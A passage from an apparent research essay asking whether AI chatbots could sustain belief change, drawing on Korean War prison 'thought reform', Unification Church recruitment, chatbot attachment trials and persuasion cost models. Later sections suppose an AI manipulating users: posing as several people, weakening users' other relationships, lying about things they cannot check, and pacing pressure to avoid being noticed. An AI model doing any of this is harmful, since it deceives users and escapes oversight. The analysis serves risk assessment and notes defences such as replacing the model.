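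A prison in Peking came closer to such an effort. It held Western missionaries, businessmen and other civilians, and put some of them in cells with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own "reform". A newcomer's cellmates accused and humiliated him day and night, for weeks or months, until he confessed sincerely. Letters and non-Communist newspapers never reached him. When he began to see his past as his cellmates did, they became friendly and helped him go further.

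Schein estimated that at most perhaps 50 Westerners went through the full process, and he described genuine conversion as rare even in the Chinese prisons. Conversion required a skilled prison staff and a prisoner who was already inclined to change. Some of the Americans who came out sympathetic to Communism later wondered how they could have believed it, and others wavered for years. A few went on believing they had been guilty. Schein thought a change was more likely to last if it fitted the person's other values and people at home supported it.

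In Hong Kong, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed former prisoners of the Communists, and he saw many of them again years later. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) reports that the Westerners commonly recovered and that the worst of the struggle was usually over within a year. The clearest exception was a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, who still defended his captors three and a half years after his release, although none of his colleagues agreed with him. Lifton thought Simon had always been drawn to total commitment. But even Simon put Catholicism first and would not give the Communists what he called a "blank check".

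Lifton's 15 Chinese interviewees had all fled to Hong Kong, so his interviews can't show how many of those who stayed were converted. Schein saw great outward conformity in China but doubted that it went deep, partly because so much criticism emerged when Mao invited it.

Comparing the camps with the Peking cells suggests that people obey when they are isolated, but sometimes come to believe when they are surrounded by believers. The comparison is limited because the two groups of prisoners were very different. Some of the civilians had spent much of their lives in China and cared deeply about its people, whereas many of the soldiers hardly knew why they were there.

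### Guests of the Unification Church

People could leave the Unification Church's residential workshops, and most did. The church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, had a reputation for brainwashing young recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend its workshops in the London area in 1979. As Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 90 percent did not join, and most of those who joined left by choice within two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

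According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 4 percent of the workshop guests were full-time members two years later. That is very low for a supposedly irresistible technique but impressive for a two-day workshop, since these people had reorganised their whole lives. The guests had volunteered, so a workshop for randomly chosen Londoners would presumably have done worse.

A movement that loses members this quickly has to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. Suppose 100 people join each year and leave at a constant rate, so that 40 percent of them remain after two years. The yearly rate of leaving is then

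$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/0.4)}{2} \approx 0.46$$

and membership levels off at $100/0.46$, or about 220. Barker in fact counted fewer than 150 members in Britain, at a time when many people believed there were tens of thousands. Growing up in the church didn't solve the problem either, since most of the first group of members' children have left too.

Recruiting through friends and relatives may work better than recruiting strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their experiments involved only strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They cite a study of friends texting each other about voting in the 2018 US midterm elections. Getting a friend to vote once is much easier than getting them to join a movement, so that study is only weak evidence about lasting commitment.

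### Which of these conditions could an AI provide?

Repeated contact is the easiest condition for a chatbot to meet, because many people already talk to one every day. In the trials described below, however, people used a chatbot for roughly five to ten minutes a day. That adds up to between two and four hours over a month, which is less time than a guest at a weekend workshop spent with the church on the first day.

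A group is harder for an AI to supply, because users know that a chatbot is only one voice. Schein thought a prisoner could dismiss one or two people who disagreed with him, but not three or more who seemed to have reached the same view independently. An AI could create a group by running several accounts that pose as different people, or by introducing its users to one another. Covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to check identities more strictly as AI improves.

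In the Korean camps, a cooperative prisoner could become a "progressive". He wore a peace dove on his lapel, moved around more freely and could have friends again. An AI can give someone tasks and praise, but a role like this is valuable mainly because other people recognise it. An AI that managed a workplace or advised a government would have more to offer, since its approval could affect a person's career.

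Commitment also tends to last when people have given something up for it. Barker met a Cambridge history graduate who had abandoned a promising career to sell flowers on the street for the church. Students at China's "revolutionary universities" publicly denounced their fathers. The experiments on dissonance and small requests give little reason to think that such sacrifices create belief by themselves, but the sacrifices leave people with less to go back to. An AI might achieve something similar by weakening its users' other relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites experiments in which flattering advice from an AI made people less inclined to act considerately towards others, though this is much less severe than cutting someone off from their family.

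The biggest difference between an ordinary chatbot and a prison is control of information. An anonymous reviewer on the CIA's website observes in *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* that prisoners heard the Communist view incessantly and could get little independent information, so they could hardly avoid coming to appreciate that view, whether or not they accepted it. Chatbot users can check a claim elsewhere, ask a friend or open a rival chatbot. An official whose AI chooses and summarises everything they read is in a weaker position, but can still hear other views outside work.

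### A month with a chatbot

The best evidence on longer relationships with AI comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cold and formal, and randomly assigned each participant to a version.

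People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet they reported more sadness at the end of each week's conversations, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI. At the end, 44 percent chose to say goodbye to it. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern.

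Attachment peaked with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put people off. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most results, which is surprising if you expect an AI's influence to come from knowing its user.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or by voice. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show what a month of ordinary use does compared with none.

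After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people who used its more expressive "engaging" voice were less dependent on it than people who typed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, found that the engaging voice reduced dependence most clearly among people who were highly dependent at the start. These findings seem to conflict with the results from Kirk and colleagues, though a lively voice differs from an AI that says it cares about you.

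### Attachment without agreement

Someone can be strongly attached to a chatbot and still disagree with it about taxes. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, social life and dependence, and Kirk and colleagues mostly measured attachment and well-being, so neither trial shows that people adopt the opinions of an AI they are fond of.

Beliefs about AI itself are a partial exception. After a month, people who used the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher than those who used the cold ones on the belief that AI systems really are conscious. The warm versions displayed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, so users may have been accepting what the AI implied about itself. No such difference appeared in a separate group who had only one conversation, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief forms only with repeated contact. But that group answered the question a month after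 their conversation, while the others had just finished twenty, so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded.

Attachment can still help an AI influence people, because it keeps them coming back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend. Within days the company restored the old model for paying customers, at least for a time. The protesters were not a random sample, so we can't infer from the episode how common such attachment is. But it shows that users' feelings can affect whether a company keeps a model running, even if the model has never asked them for help.

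### Does persuasion wear off with repetition?

Repeated contact also gives people more chances to notice that a persuader is unreliable. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while a partner tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The partner was either a human, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the first question, people followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human's. Claude's success rate then fell by about one percentage point per question, while the humans' rate stayed the same.

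Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later compliance with Claude fell from 73 to 61 percent. Resisting a human who argued for the wrong answer made no clear difference to later compliance. The researchers also found that Claude repeated rhetorical patterns more than people did, which could have made its tactics easier to spot.

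Participants were resisting bad advice more than repetition. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the researchers had warned participants that their partner might not be helpful. An adviser that is right 99 times out of 100 would give its user much less reason to doubt it. Similarly, people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues got used to the AI's charm, but they continued to rate it as equally helpful.

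People must also be able to recognise bad advice. In the British policy conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Quiz takers sometimes knew the answer already, but few people know the statistics on housing or immigration. An AI adviser that lied only about things its user couldn't check might therefore keep its influence for a long time.

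### What does it cost to get someone's attention?

Outside paid studies, most people have no reason to spend 15 minutes with a persuader. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, divide political persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning.

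A million dollars would persuade roughly 14,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This is a useful but modest saving for a campaign, much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest. If only 14 percent of the effect remained after ten months, as in the longest follow-up, the cost per lasting convert would be around $340 to $530. Fading effects would also raise the cost per lasting convert for traditional campaigning.

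Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy through persuasion, because it is hard to get enough people to talk to them. They also conclude that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots.

These estimates apply to an outsider who has to find an audience. A popular chatbot already has one, since people come to it with questions. It could slip persuasion into ordinary answers at almost no extra cost. But the company that runs it decides which model those people talk to.

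### Can an adviser keep renewing a fading effect?

If an AI can talk to someone every week, it may not matter that each conversation's effect mostly disappears within months. A simple model shows how well this could work. Suppose the AI talks to a person at random times, $a$ times a month on average, and each conversation leaves their rating $M$ points above their original view. A rival talks to them $b$ times a month and leaves it $M$ points below. Between conversations, the effect fades at a monthly rate $\lambda$. In the long run, the average effect is

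$$\bar{\Delta} = M\,\frac{a-b}{a+b+\lambda}$$

The earlier follow-ups suggest values of about 12.9 points for $M$ and 1.24 for $\lambda$, leaving aside the small part of the effect that may be permanent:

| AI conversations per month | Rival conversations per month | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 0 | 9.8 points |
| 30 | 0 | 12.4 points |
| 30 | 4 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0 points |

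With no rival, a weekly conversation would maintain about three-quarters of the immediate effect indefinitely. An AI that talks to someone every day would still do well against a rival who talks to them once a week. An equally persuasive rival with equal access would cancel the effect.

The renewal argument is therefore right that influence can last without lasting belief change. In the prisons, for example, many prisoners cooperated for as long as their captors controlled them. But nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain a change of opinion, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question.

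In the model, the hundredth conversation works as well as the first. If instead each one moved the person 5 percent less than the one before, the twentieth would move them only 38 percent as far as the first. Useful and mostly honest advice would probably lose its effect more slowly than this, and obvious pressure more quickly.

Each renewal also gives the person another chance to notice what the AI is doing. If that chance were 1 percent per conversation, an AI that raised the subject every week would have a 59 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year, while one that raised it every day would have less than a 3 percent chance. The AI therefore has to choose between a stronger effect and a lower risk of being noticed, unless it can make its influence very hard to recognise.

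Rivals can strengthen the influence they oppose. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children from new religious movements. Barker reports that these members often returned more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, although most members would eventually have left on their own. Someone attached to an AI might react the same way if their family or employer suddenly took it away.

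The argument is most convincing when a person consults the AI just before making a decision. The effect has to last only a few minutes, and the AI can argue its case when the decision comes up instead of every week. But this depends on the person asking the same AI each time and not asking anyone else. An organisation could interrupt this influence without changing anyone's mind, by replacing the model or requiring a second opinion from someone who doesn't use it.
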